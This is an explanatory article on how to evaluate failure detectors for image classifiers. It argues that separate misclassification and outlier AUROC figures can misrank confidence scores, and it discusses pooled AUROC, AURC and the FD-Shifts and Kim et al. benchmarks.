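# Evaluating failure detection when misclassified and novel inputs both count as failures

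## Classifiers that reject inputs, and the ways they fail

In machine learning, failure detection is the task of spotting a classifier's wrong predictions as it makes them, without knowing the right answers. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes learned from labelled examples, even if the input belongs to none of them. A failure detector gives each prediction a confidence score, and the system rejects any prediction that scores below a chosen threshold. A good confidence score is high for correct predictions and low for failures. Researchers have measured the quality of these scores in several incompatible ways, mostly because they started from different ideas of what a failure is.

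Rejecting an input only helps if something sensible happens next. In the deployments that *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) considers, the system asks a person to step in when the confidence score is low. The dangerous case is then a wrong prediction with a high score, because nobody checks it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes how classifiers often "fail silently" in this way, giving the example of a medical diagnosis model that stays highly confident on difficult cases it should flag for a doctor. Nearly all work in this area aims to reduce these silent failures.

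### Scores and thresholds

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. Suppose it is a neural network of the usual kind. For each photograph the network computes two raw outputs, called logits, one per class. A final step called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

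$$p(\text{ape}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{ape}}}}{e^{v_{\text{ape}}} + e^{v_{\text{bear}}}}$$

With logits of 4 for ape and 1 for bear, the probability of ape is about 0.95. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the simplest confidence score, called the softmax baseline. Among the many alternatives, some measure how far an input lies from the training data, and others average over several runs of the network. Jaeger and colleagues count any function as a confidence score if its output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions.

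Here are eight photographs with invented scores. The failure label in the last column is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct prediction.

| Photograph | Predicted label | Confidence score | Failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | ape | 0.98 | 0 |
| Clear bear | bear | 0.91 | 0 |
| Distant bear | bear | 0.62 | 0 |
| Ape half hidden by leaves | bear | 0.70 | 1 |
| Blurred ape | ape | 0.66 | 0 |
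| Ape of a breed absent from training | bear | 0.84 | 1 |
| Meerkat | bear | 0.75 | 1 |
| House number | ape | 0.55 | 1 |

With the threshold at 0.80, the system accepts the two clear photographs and the ape of the unseen breed. Accepting that ape is a silent failure. Coverage, the share of inputs on which the system accepts the prediction, is three in eight. The system also rejects the distant bear and the blurred ape, which the classifier labelled correctly. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the silent failure, and the system accepts only the two clear photographs. Lowering it to 0.60 admits the distant bear and the blurred ape, but also three failures. No threshold accepts all four correct predictions and none of the failures, because the ape of the unseen breed scores higher than the distant bear and the blurred ape.

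### Misclassified, shifted and novel inputs

For a photograph of an ape or a bear, the failure label is a plain comparison between the predicted label ŷ and the true one y:

$$y_f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \end{cases}$$

Neither of the classifier's two classes is correct for a meerkat, so its failure label is 1 whatever the classifier outputs. Retraining on the same two classes can't change that, but a retrained classifier may label the half-hidden ape correctly, which would change the ape's failure label to 0. This difference matters when comparing methods.

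The half-hidden ape is a misclassified input because it belongs to one of the trained classes but gets the wrong label. Jaeger and colleagues list several reasons this happens even on inputs that resemble the training data, including missing evidence in the image and a poorly fitted model.

The blurred ape and the ape of the unseen breed are examples of covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves them in one of the trained classes. Other examples are scans from a different hospital's machine and satellite images taken in a different season. A shifted input counts as a failure only if the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier gets the blurred ape right and the ape of the unseen breed wrong, so only the latter counts as a misclassified input.

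Novel inputs, such as the meerkat and the house number, belong to none of the trained classes. Jaeger and colleagues call this new-class shift and divide it by context. A meerkat is near novelty because the picture still shows an animal and only the species is new. A house number is far novelty because it comes from a different classification task. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction, but they ask whether the new class shares a broader category with a trained one. For a classifier of tigers and lions, a leopard is near and a car is far. The two definitions will usually agree. Jaeger and colleagues also object to calling cases like the meerkat "near", arguing that blurred apes and unseen breeds are nearer still and that tests of novelty detection leave these out.

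The softmax can't assign any probability to "neither". Its probabilities for ape and bear must add up to 1, so the higher one is always at least 0.5, and the meerkat's 0.75 reflects only how much larger the logit for bear was than the logit for ape. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted class received an average probability of 91%. They attributed such high probabilities to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

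Older work on rejection has names for the two reasons to hold a prediction back. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous input lies where the classes overlap, usually close to the boundary between them, while a novel one lies where there was little or no training data. (Novelty in this sense is a bit broader than a new class, since a very rare kind of ape would qualify.)

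Some methods distinguish inputs rejected as ambiguous from those rejected as novel. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. With two classes, the system accepts an input only if its set contains exactly one label. It rejects the input as ambiguous if the set contains both labels, and as novel if the set is empty. A single confidence score combines both reasons into one number. That is fine for the decision itself, since the system should reject the input either way, but one ranking then has to put two quite different kinds of input at the bottom.

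### AUROC and its two uses

The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, sweep the threshold across all the scores and, at each setting, plot the share of good cases that pass against the share of bad cases that pass. The area under it has a much simpler reading: it is the probability that a randomly drawn good case has a higher score than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. (Many papers multiply by 100.)

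AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident classifier can still score well. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave its wrong predictions an average probability of 80%, which is misleading if taken at face value. But the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 93%, because most correct predictions had even higher probabilities.

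Everything then hangs on which cases count as good and which as bad, and there are two established answers.

The misclassification AUROC compares correct predictions with wrong ones, both on familiar inputs. In the table above, the familiar inputs are the first four, which are ordinary photographs of apes and bears, so the calculation excludes the meerkat and the house number. The classifier labels three of the four correctly, with scores of 0.98, 0.91 and 0.62, and one wrongly, with a score of 0.70. The wrong prediction scores below two of the three correct ones, so the misclassification AUROC is 2/3, or about 0.67.

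The outlier AUROC compares familiar inputs with novel ones, whether or not the classifier got the familiar ones right. The same four photographs now form the good group, and the meerkat (0.75) and the house number (0.55) form the bad group. Two of the four photographs score above the meerkat and all four above the house number, so the familiar input scores higher in six of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

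The half-hidden ape is a bad case in the misclassification AUROC but a good one in the outlier AUROC. Its score of 0.70 against the house number's 0.55 therefore counts as a success in the outlier AUROC, even though the classifier was wrong about both. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) describes the same thing in terms of three groups: correct predictions, misclassified inputs and novel inputs. Tests of novelty detection group the misclassified inputs with the correct predictions. Someone who wants to reject every failure needs them grouped with the novel inputs, as in a pooled AUROC.

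Neither calculation includes the blurred ape or the unseen breed, which reflects common practice. Jaeger and colleagues found that researchers who study misclassification had tested almost exclusively on data resembling the training set, while those who study novelty had tested only on new classes. It is also unclear whether an outlier AUROC should count a blurred ape as an outlier, since people can reasonably disagree about how much blur is enough, but not about whether the classifier labeled the photograph correctly.

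### How the research lines separated

Rejection is much older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read printed characters spoiled by worn type or electrical noise. The design had one channel for each character and another for rejection, and one of its criteria was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. In its familiar form, Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold.

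Chow's rule is essentially the softmax baseline, but his analysis assumed full knowledge of the underlying probability distributions, which a neural network only estimates. A meerkat has no true probability of being an ape or a bear, so the proof that the rule is optimal doesn't apply to novel inputs.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for this line of work. They described the principle behind most existing rejection mechanisms as "when in doubt, refuse to classify", and complained that very little theory described how much accuracy a classifier could gain for a given loss of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method that takes a trained deep network and an error rate chosen by the user, and rejects as many inputs as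 it must to stay within that rate with high probability. They counted an error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the right class was missing from the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while accepting almost 60% of the test images. In all this work, the failures were misclassified inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel extended the problem to novel inputs. Their paper presented error detection and out-of-distribution detection as two related tasks and tested the softmax baseline on both, across images, text and speech, but reported them in separate tables, each with its own AUROC. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". On CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC was 93 for detecting errors and 95 for telling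 the test images from photographs of scenes. The gap was larger for a classifier of newsgroup posts, where the AUROC was 89 for errors and 75 for posts from five newsgroups left out of training.

Two details of those experiments recur in later work. The paper's general description of the method puts only correctly classified examples in the familiar group, but in the image experiments that group included all test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the network misclassified about a fifth of those images, and the evaluation still treated them as cases that should get a high score.

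One experiment used a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and its "out of distribution" inputs were product reviews and short snippets by professional film critics. These inputs are covariate shifts. They are still positive or negative, so the classifier could well label them correctly, but the outlier AUROC improves when it gives them low confidence, even where its prediction is right.

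Later researchers mostly studied how to detect either misclassified inputs or novel ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, compared their method with the softmax baseline only at detecting out-of-distribution images, and reported a large and consistent improvement. Other groups proposed scores based on distances between an input's internal features and those of the training data. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, describe these scores as aimed more at out-of-distribution inputs than at misclassification, where simple scores computed from the network's output remain hard to outperform. Kim and colleagues tabulated a dozen or so earlier papers and found that most had tested only misclassified inputs or only novel ones. Moon and colleagues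 (2020) had tested both, in separate experiments on different pairings of datasets.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) still describe two thriving research communities that have their own benchmarks and specialised algorithms and mostly treat the problems as independent. Jaeger and colleagues had already noticed that papers from all of these lines of research tend to state much the same goal, catching a classifier's silent failures in real use, but then test for only some of those failures.

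## Why separate AUROC figures misrank methods

Hendrycks and Gimpel covered both kinds of failure by reporting a misclassification AUROC and an outlier AUROC side by side. But the outlier AUROC partly measures an ability that is useless to a system that rejects every failure. The two figures together also don't determine how well a confidence score separates correct predictions from failures, so they can favour the worse method.

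Another problem is that changing the classifier also changes which predictions are failures, so each method that does this ends up with its own test set.

### Three groups and three win rates

Divide the test inputs into correct predictions (C), misclassified inputs (M) and novel inputs (O, for outlier), and write $n_C$, $n_M$ and $n_O$ for the number in each group. For any two groups, the win rate is the AUROC between them:

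- $a_{CM}$ is how often a correct prediction scores higher than a misclassified input.
- $a_{CO}$ is how often a correct prediction scores higher than a novel input.
- $a_{MO}$ is how often a misclassified input scores higher than a novel input.

The misclassification AUROC is simply $a_{CM}$. In the outlier AUROC, the good case is any familiar input, so it can come from C or from M. The result is an average of two win rates, weighted by the sizes of those groups:

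$$\text{Outlier AUROC} = \frac{n_C\,a_{CO} + n_M\,a_{MO}}{n_C + n_M}$$

In the pooled AUROC, the good case is always a correct prediction, and the bad case can come from M or from O:

$$\text{Pooled AUROC} = \frac{n_M\,a_{CM} + n_O\,a_{CO}}{n_M + n_O}$$

The pooled AUROC rightly excludes $a_{MO}$, because the relative ranking of misclassified inputs and outliers doesn't matter if the system should reject both. The outlier AUROC includes $a_{MO}$, so it can rise when the classifier assigns higher confidence to inputs it misclassifies.

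The ape and bear photographs show this happening. Without the two shifted ones, there are three correct predictions (0.98, 0.91 and 0.62), the mislabelled half-hidden ape (0.70), the meerkat (0.75) and the house number (0.55). Now vary the score of the half-hidden ape and keep everything else the same:

| Score of the half-hidden ape | Misclassification AUROC | Outlier AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
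| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.70 (as before) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The confidence score gets worse from the top row to the bottom because the system assigns higher confidence to a wrong label. The pooled AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.67, but the outlier AUROC rises from 0.63 to 0.88.

The weight on $a_{MO}$ in the outlier AUROC is $n_M/(n_C+n_M)$, the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs. This useless term hardly matters when the classifier is right 96% of the time, because it gets only 4% of the weight, but it gets 25% when the classifier is right 75% of the time.

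### A worked comparison

Suppose a classifier labels 800 familiar inputs correctly and 200 wrongly, and the test set also has 1,000 novel inputs. Two invented methods, A and B, attach confidence scores to the same predictions:

| Method | $a_{CM}$ | $a_{CO}$ | $a_{MO}$ | Outlier AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.820 | 0.897 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.892 |

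For method A, the outlier AUROC is (800 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 0.820, and the pooled AUROC is (200 × 0.88 + 1,000 × 0.90) / 1,200 = 0.897. For method B, the same calculations give an outlier AUROC of 0.896 and a pooled AUROC of 0.892.

B looks far better at novelty detection but is slightly worse at detecting failures of both kinds. Its outlier AUROC is higher by 0.076, and only 0.016 of that comes from ranking correct predictions above novel inputs more often. The other 0.060 comes from ranking wrong predictions above novel inputs more often, which prevents no silent failures, since both are failures.

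B detects novel inputs better but has a much lower misclassification AUROC, 0.75 against 0.88. The published figures overstate what B offers in this trade-off, because they show a gain of 0.076 in novelty detection when the useful gain is 0.02.

The obvious repair is to average the two AUROCs. That gives 0.850 for A and 0.823 for B, which happens to be the right order for this test set. The weights are wrong, though:

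| Measure | Weight on $a_{CM}$ | Weight on $a_{CO}$ | Weight on $a_{MO}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two AUROCs | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |

Novel inputs make up five sixths of the failures in this test set, but the average gives misclassification half the weight. That weight stays the same however many novel inputs there are, because neither of the two figures depends on $n_O$. With 2,000 novel inputs instead of 1,000, the pooled AUROC would be 0.898 for A and 0.905 for B, so B would now be the better method, but the average would still be 0.850 for A and 0.823 for B.

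No formula can recover the pooled AUROC from the two separate AUROCs alone. Another method could have win rates of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.30, in the same order as in the table. Its misclassification AUROC would be 0.88 and its outlier AUROC 0.82, the same as for A, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.938. Two methods can therefore have the same pair of published figures and differ by four points on the real task. The pooled AUROC depends on $a_{CO}$, which nobody can work out from the outlier AUROC without also knowing $a_{MO}$.

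### Energy against the softmax baseline

Xia and Bouganis found a real case of this with Energy, a score that other researchers had designed for detecting novel inputs. It uses the logits directly instead of turning them into probabilities first:

$$\text{Energy} = \log \sum_k e^{v_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the logit for class $k$. (In this form, a higher value means more confidence.) The softmax baseline depends only on the differences between logits, while Energy also depends on how large they are. Three more photographs, with invented logits, show what that does:

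| Photograph | Logits (ape, bear) | Softmax baseline | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape in plain view, labelled "ape" | 4, 1 | 0.95 | 4.05 |
| Ape in deep shade, labelled "bear" | 3.6, 4 | 0.60 | 4.51 |
| Street sign, labelled "ape" | 1, −2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The softmax baseline gives the street sign and the clear ape the same score, because the two logits are three apart in both cases. Energy gives the sign a lower score than the clear ape, because neither of the sign's logits is large. But Energy gives its highest score to the ape in deep shade, where there is strong evidence for both classes and the classifier picks the wrong one. The softmax baseline correctly gives that photograph the lowest score.

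Xia and Bouganis give a general reason to expect this. Training pushes the softmax probabilities towards the true probability of each class given the image, so scores computed from them should predict well whether the predicted label is right. A score that departs from those probabilities may detect novel inputs better, but it will probably detect misclassifications less well.

Their test used ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, as the familiar data and nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection as the novel data. They trained the same type of network five times and averaged the results. The networks misclassified 19% of the familiar test images. Energy and the softmax baseline scored the same predictions, so any difference in their results comes only from how they ranked those predictions.

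Energy was better than the softmax baseline at separating familiar images from novel ones, which the outlier AUROC measures. It was much worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones, with an $a_{CM}$ of 82.1% against the baseline's 90.4%. On $a_{CO}$ the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% for Energy and 94.2% for the baseline. Energy's advantage at novelty detection therefore came from $a_{MO}$, because it gave wrong predictions higher scores, closer to those of correct predictions and further from those of novel images.

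These win rates are enough to work out the pooled AUROC. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, it is about 93.6% for the softmax baseline and 92.2% for Energy. No other mix of familiar and iNaturalist images would put Energy ahead, because it is lower on both win rates used in the calculation, although only barely on $a_{CO}$.

In the same experiment, when each method's threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the softmax baseline lets through 52% of the wrong predictions and 33% of the iNaturalist images, while Energy lets through 70% and 32%. On 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images, Energy would let through about 340 more wrong predictions and 150 fewer novel images than the baseline.

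iNaturalist is only one of nine novel datasets in the study, and Energy does better on some of the others. Averaged over all nine, its $a_{CO}$ is 92.1% against 91.0% for the softmax baseline, a real improvement of about a point. With equal numbers of familiar and novel images, that still isn't enough to make up for the loss on misclassified inputs, and the pooled AUROC comes to about 90.5% for Energy and 90.9% for the baseline.

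Xia and Bouganis found that the other novelty detectors in the comparison also mostly improved on the baseline by sacrificing the separation between correct and wrong predictions. For one of them, GradNorm, $a_{CM}$ was 60% on the main network and only 50%, no better than guessing, on another. The softmax baseline confuses a larger number of familiar images with novel ones, but the classifier had got most of those familiar images wrong, so rejecting them does little harm.

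### How far the rankings move

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect across a wider set of methods. They ranked twelve confidence scores by the usual outlier AUROC, then again after removing the misclassified inputs. This left only correct predictions and novel inputs, so the second ranking is by $a_{CO}$.

For CIFAR-100 classifiers with CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, removing the misclassified inputs changes the usual ranking considerably. The softmax baseline rises from seventh to second, while a score based on the highest logit, averaged over several runs of the network, drops from first to sixth.

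The rankings barely change for classifiers that read house numbers, again with CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs. Only one of the twelve scores moves by more than two places. This fits the formula for the outlier AUROC, since the house-number classifiers are about 96% accurate and the CIFAR-100 classifiers only about 75%.

Changes in rank exaggerate the effect. Ten of the twelve scores in the CIFAR-100 comparison have $a_{CO}$ values within 1.2 percentage points of each other, so a small distortion is enough to reorder them. But papers on new methods often claim improvements of about that size, and the distortion could then decide which method looks best.

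### Cross-entropy against CutMix

Separate figures can also rank training methods differently. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, the standard training objective, and another with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. The novel inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST.

The CutMix network had the higher outlier AUROC, but the cross-entropy network had the better AURC on the familiar images alone. This means that its accepted predictions had a lower error rate, averaged over the possible thresholds. These two figures alone give no principled way to choose between the networks. The cross-entropy network scored better on the paper's combined measures, which apply one threshold for novelty and another for likely errors.

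As evidence of a real trade-off between the two kinds of training, this is rather weak. The disagreement depends on the choice of novel images and on the score used to detect them, a method called KLM. In the paper's wider tests of the cross-entropy network, KLM was worse than the softmax baseline at novelty detection. When Li and colleagues used the softmax baseline throughout and six novel datasets, cross-entropy was better on both counts:

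| Training | Outlier AUROC, near novel | Outlier AUROC, far novel | AURC × 1000, familiar only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.8% | 79.3% | 61.6 | 77.3% |
| CutMix | 77.7% | 76.5% | 68.7 | 77.8% |

The CutMix network's AURC also had a standard deviation of about 7 over three runs, as large as the gap between the two networks. So the example shows that separate figures can rank two networks in opposite orders, but not that CutMix generally helps with novel inputs.

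A pooled AUROC wouldn't have settled the comparison either, because the two networks make different mistakes. Groups C and M therefore contain different images for each network.

### Test sets that depend on the classifier

Any method that retrains the classifier or otherwise alters its predictions changes the failure labels used to evaluate it. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as each method creating its own test set.

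If a retrained classifier gave the six photographs the same confidence scores as before but labeled the distant bear as an ape, it would make one more mistake. The distant bear had the lowest score of the three correct predictions, at 0.62, so the remaining two would score higher than every failure. The misclassification AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 1.00 and the pooled AUROC from 0.78 to 1.00. With the threshold at 0.60, the system would accept the same five photographs, but three of them would be failures instead of two.

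The extra mistake improves both AUROCs because it is easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues make the same argument with three imaginary methods that produce identical confidence scores. One lowers the classifier's accuracy, another changes its predictions but not its accuracy, and the third changes neither. The method that lowers accuracy gets the best AUROC.

Xia and Bouganis point out that a classifier with only one correct prediction would get a perfect result on a related measure if that prediction had the highest score, and the same is true of AUROC. They avoid this problem by comparing only scores that leave the classifier unchanged, which makes the comparison fair but excludes every method that changes the training.

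Switching to another ranking measure doesn't necessarily help. Some papers treat errors as the class to detect and report average precision, which is roughly the share of errors among rejected predictions, averaged over thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues note that this measure is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier gets the most inputs wrong.

This problem affects the outlier AUROC less, since a meerkat is novel whatever the classifier predicts. But the outlier AUROC has that advantage only because it doesn't measure whether the classifier's predictions are right.

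### ConfidNet against dropout softmax

Letting each method determine its own test set has affected a published comparison. ConfidNet is an extra network trained on top of a finished classifier to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. This estimate serves as the confidence score, and the classifier's predictions don't change.

The competing method was the softmax baseline with Monte Carlo dropout. This technique runs the classifier many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and averages the resulting class probabilities. The highest average is the confidence score. Averaging can also change the predicted class, so the method has a different set of failures from the original classifier.

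According to Jaeger and colleagues, the paper that introduced ConfidNet reported a better misclassification AUROC than dropout softmax on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated the comparison and confirmed the result, but they also measured accuracy and AURC:

| | CIFAR-10: ConfidNet | CIFAR-10: dropout softmax | CIFAR-100: ConfidNet | CIFAR-100: dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification AUROC (higher is better) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
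| Accuracy (higher is better) | 94.3% | 94.5% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| AURC × 1000 (lower is better) | 5.32 | 5.23 | 72.7 | 67.0 |

ConfidNet ranks its failures better, but dropout softmax has fewer failures. On CIFAR-100, dropout softmax is 2.2 percentage points more accurate, which means about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images. Dropout softmax also has the better AURC, which reflects both ranking and accuracy, on both datasets.

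The CIFAR-10 differences, 0.1 points in AUROC and 0.2 in accuracy, are too small to mean much. The CIFAR-100 result is much clearer. ConfidNet ranks first of the twelve scores by misclassification AUROC but sixth by AURC. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, such as blurred ones, it ranks first by misclassification AUROC and eighth by AURC.

ConfidNet's AUROC may be higher partly because its failures are easier to detect. The errors that dropout softmax avoids could well be borderline cases with low confidence scores, like the distant bear, and these raise ConfidNet's AUROC when it detects them. The published averages can't show how much of the 1.4-point difference comes from this.

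Publishing accuracy next to the AUROC makes the problem visible, but readers must still decide whether 1.4 points of AUROC are worth more than 2.2 points of accuracy, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC largely because it combines the two by measuring the error rate among accepted predictions.

### When separate figures are useful

Separate figures are still worth publishing alongside the combined one. Method B in the worked example has a pooled AUROC of 0.892, which seems respectable, but it ranks a wrong prediction above a correct one a quarter of the time. Anyone trying to improve B would need to know that, and the pooled figure doesn't show it.

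Kim and colleagues found that methods that detected misclassified inputs well did poorly on novel ones, and that popular novelty detectors could make the detection of misclassified inputs worse. They could discover this only by testing each kind of detection separately.

Jaeger and colleagues also want to keep a separate test for novel inputs, even though they are among the strongest critics of the outlier AUROC. They would remove misclassified inputs from that test. Leaving these inputs in the good group rewards a method that misses them, and moving them to the bad group would mix two tasks in one test. With them removed, the test measures how well the score separates correct predictions from novel inputs.

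Some systems also need to treat the two failures differently. Li and colleagues describe one that first checks whether an input is familiar and, if it is, then checks whether to trust the label. A hospital might want this for its scans. If the classifier has low confidence in its label for a chest scan, a radiologist should read the scan, but a knee scan sent by mistake should go back to the department it came from. For that hospital, $a_{MO}$ has some value, because a score that ranks misclassified chest scans above knee scans helps to send each to the right place.

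Some tasks also have no classifier, such as looking for anything unusual in unlabelled sensor readings. Without a classifier, there are no class predictions to get wrong, so it is right to label inputs only by whether they are outliers, as Jaeger and colleagues accept.

For a fixed classifier, the most useful pair of figures is $a_{CM}$ and $a_{CO}$, which Xia and Bouganis report. Both compare correct predictions with one type of failure, so they show where a method is weak without rewarding confident mistakes. Readers can also combine them into a pooled AUROC for the mix of failures they expect, using the classifier's error rate and their estimate of the share of inputs that will be novel. If the system sends the two types of failure to different places, $a_{MO}$ is also worth reporting separately.

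## Deciding what counts as a failure and building the test sets

To test a confidence score, an evaluator needs a set of inputs and a failure label for each. Researchers disagree about whether to include shifted inputs, and about whether misclassified and novel inputs should appear in the same test. They have found that many supposedly novel test images show a class the model was trained on, so their failure labels are unreliable.

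### Splitting a dataset into familiar and novel classes

Kim and colleagues built two benchmarks for what they call unknown detection, in which wrong predictions and novel inputs share one failure label. The smaller benchmark starts from CIFAR-100, whose classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. They picked two classes at random from each superclass as familiar and used the other three as near novel classes. In the "fish" superclass, for example, a classifier might be trained on sharks and rays, while aquarium fish, flatfish and trout appear only in the test set.

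For the larger benchmark, Kim and colleagues used ImageNet and WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from broad to narrow. The familiar classes are the 200 in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, but here the images keep their original resolution. Any other ImageNet class could serve as near novel if it shared a parent in WordNet with a familiar class. For example, can openers qualified because they come under "hand tool", as do plungers, which are familiar. Kim and colleagues drew 200 near novel classes at random from these candidates and took the far novel images from other datasets.

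| Role | CIFAR benchmark | ImageNet benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, training | CIFAR-40: 18,000 | ImageNet-200: 250,000 |
| Familiar, validation | CIFAR-40: 2,000 | ImageNet-200: 10,000 |
| Familiar, test | CIFAR-40: 4,000 | ImageNet-200: 10,000 |
| Near novel | CIFAR-60: 6,000 | Near ImageNet-200: 10,000 |
| Far novel | Scenes (LSUN-FIX): 4,000 | Dishes (Food-32): 10,000 |
| | House numbers (SVHN): 4,000 | Objects (Caltech-45): 4,792 |
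| | Textures (DTD): 5,640 | Places (Places-82): 10,000 |
| | Random noise: 10,000 | |

The main result for each method is a single AURC over the familiar test images and all the novel ones. Novel inputs make up 88% of the CIFAR test and 78% of the ImageNet test because of the sizes of the datasets, not because a deployed system is estimated to meet that many. A third of the novel inputs in the CIFAR test are random noise. The softmax baseline's AUROC for telling familiar images from this noise varied widely over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

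### Removing classes that overlap

If a far novel dataset includes a trained class, some of its images will have the wrong failure label. Kim and colleagues therefore looked up the class names of the far datasets in WordNet. For the ImageNet benchmark, they dropped a class if its WordNet entry, or any sibling, ancestor or descendant of that entry, was an ImageNet class. For example, they dropped every class with "knife" in its name. To allow for differences in naming, they also looked up "chimp" as "chimpanzee" and "cup cakes" as "cup", "cake" and "cupcake". This left 32 of 101 food classes, 45 of 256 object classes and 82 of 365 place classes.

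Some detection methods train on examples of outliers or use them to choose their settings. Using the test's own novel classes for this would give a method an unfair advantage, so Kim and colleagues set aside separate images. In the ImageNet benchmark, these come from 394 other ImageNet classes. In the CIFAR benchmark, they come from Tiny ImageNet. Kim and colleagues removed 42 of its 200 classes because they matched a CIFAR-100 class or were a narrower kind of one, such as school buses.

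Checking class names can't catch every overlap, because a name describes only the main subject of a photograph. If teapots are a trained class, a photograph labelled as a kitchen may still show one. Xia and Bouganis reused this benchmark and left out some of its novel datasets after finding images of familiar classes in them. They kept the near novel set and Caltech-45, but not Food-32 or Places-82.

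### The test sets in FD-Shifts

Jaeger and colleagues set three requirements for their benchmark, FD-Shifts. First, it should use a single measure that works for any confidence score and accounts for how a method changes the classifier's accuracy, which rules out AUROC. Second, it should cover a varied set of realistic failure sources, like those researchers already use to test classifiers' robustness. Third, wherever there is a classifier, the failure labels should record whether its predictions are wrong, not whether an input is an outlier.

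The benchmark uses six main datasets. The table gives the number of test images of each type.

| Dataset | Familiar | Corrupted | Sub-class shift | Novel, from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25,032 | – | – | 30,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 750,000 | – | 46,032 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 750,000 | 11,400 | 46,032 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 7,154 | – | 42,791 | – |
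| CAMELYON-17 (tissue samples) | 32,560 | – | 85,054 | – |
| BREEDS-Entity-13 (broad ImageNet classes) | 9,000 | – | 167,592 | – |

The 750,000 corrupted images are copies of 10,000 test images, each damaged in 15 ways at five strengths. "Sub-class shift" covers images from new sites, such as another hospital, and unseen varieties of a trained class. Novel inputs come from SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Each of the first three is the training dataset in one experiment and a source of novel inputs in others. Jaeger and colleagues also created novel inputs by leaving 40% of the classes in SVHN and iWildCam out of training, with a new random choice for each of five runs.

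For the sub-class shift on CIFAR-100, a classifier was trained to recognise superclasses, with one class of each left out of training. The superclass "vehicles 2" was dropped because it overlapped too obviously with "vehicles 1".

An evaluator has to fix the list of labels before deciding which inputs are novel. Suppose a classifier learns the label "fish" from training images that include no trout. It can still label a trout correctly, so the trout is a shifted input. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, a classifier that has learned only sharks and rays has no correct label for a trout, so the trout is novel. Kim and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar dog breed is novel to a classifier of breeds but not to one that separates dogs from cats.

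### The misclassified inputs that FD-Shifts removes

FD-Shifts reports results for each type of test set in a separate column. For the novel-input columns, Jaeger and colleagues first remove the misclassified images from the familiar test set, as they did when they re-ranked the twelve confidence scores, so FD-Shifts never tests the two kinds of failure together.

The removal keeps these columns focused on novelty. Misclassified images still count as failures in the columns for familiar, corrupted and sub-class-shifted images.

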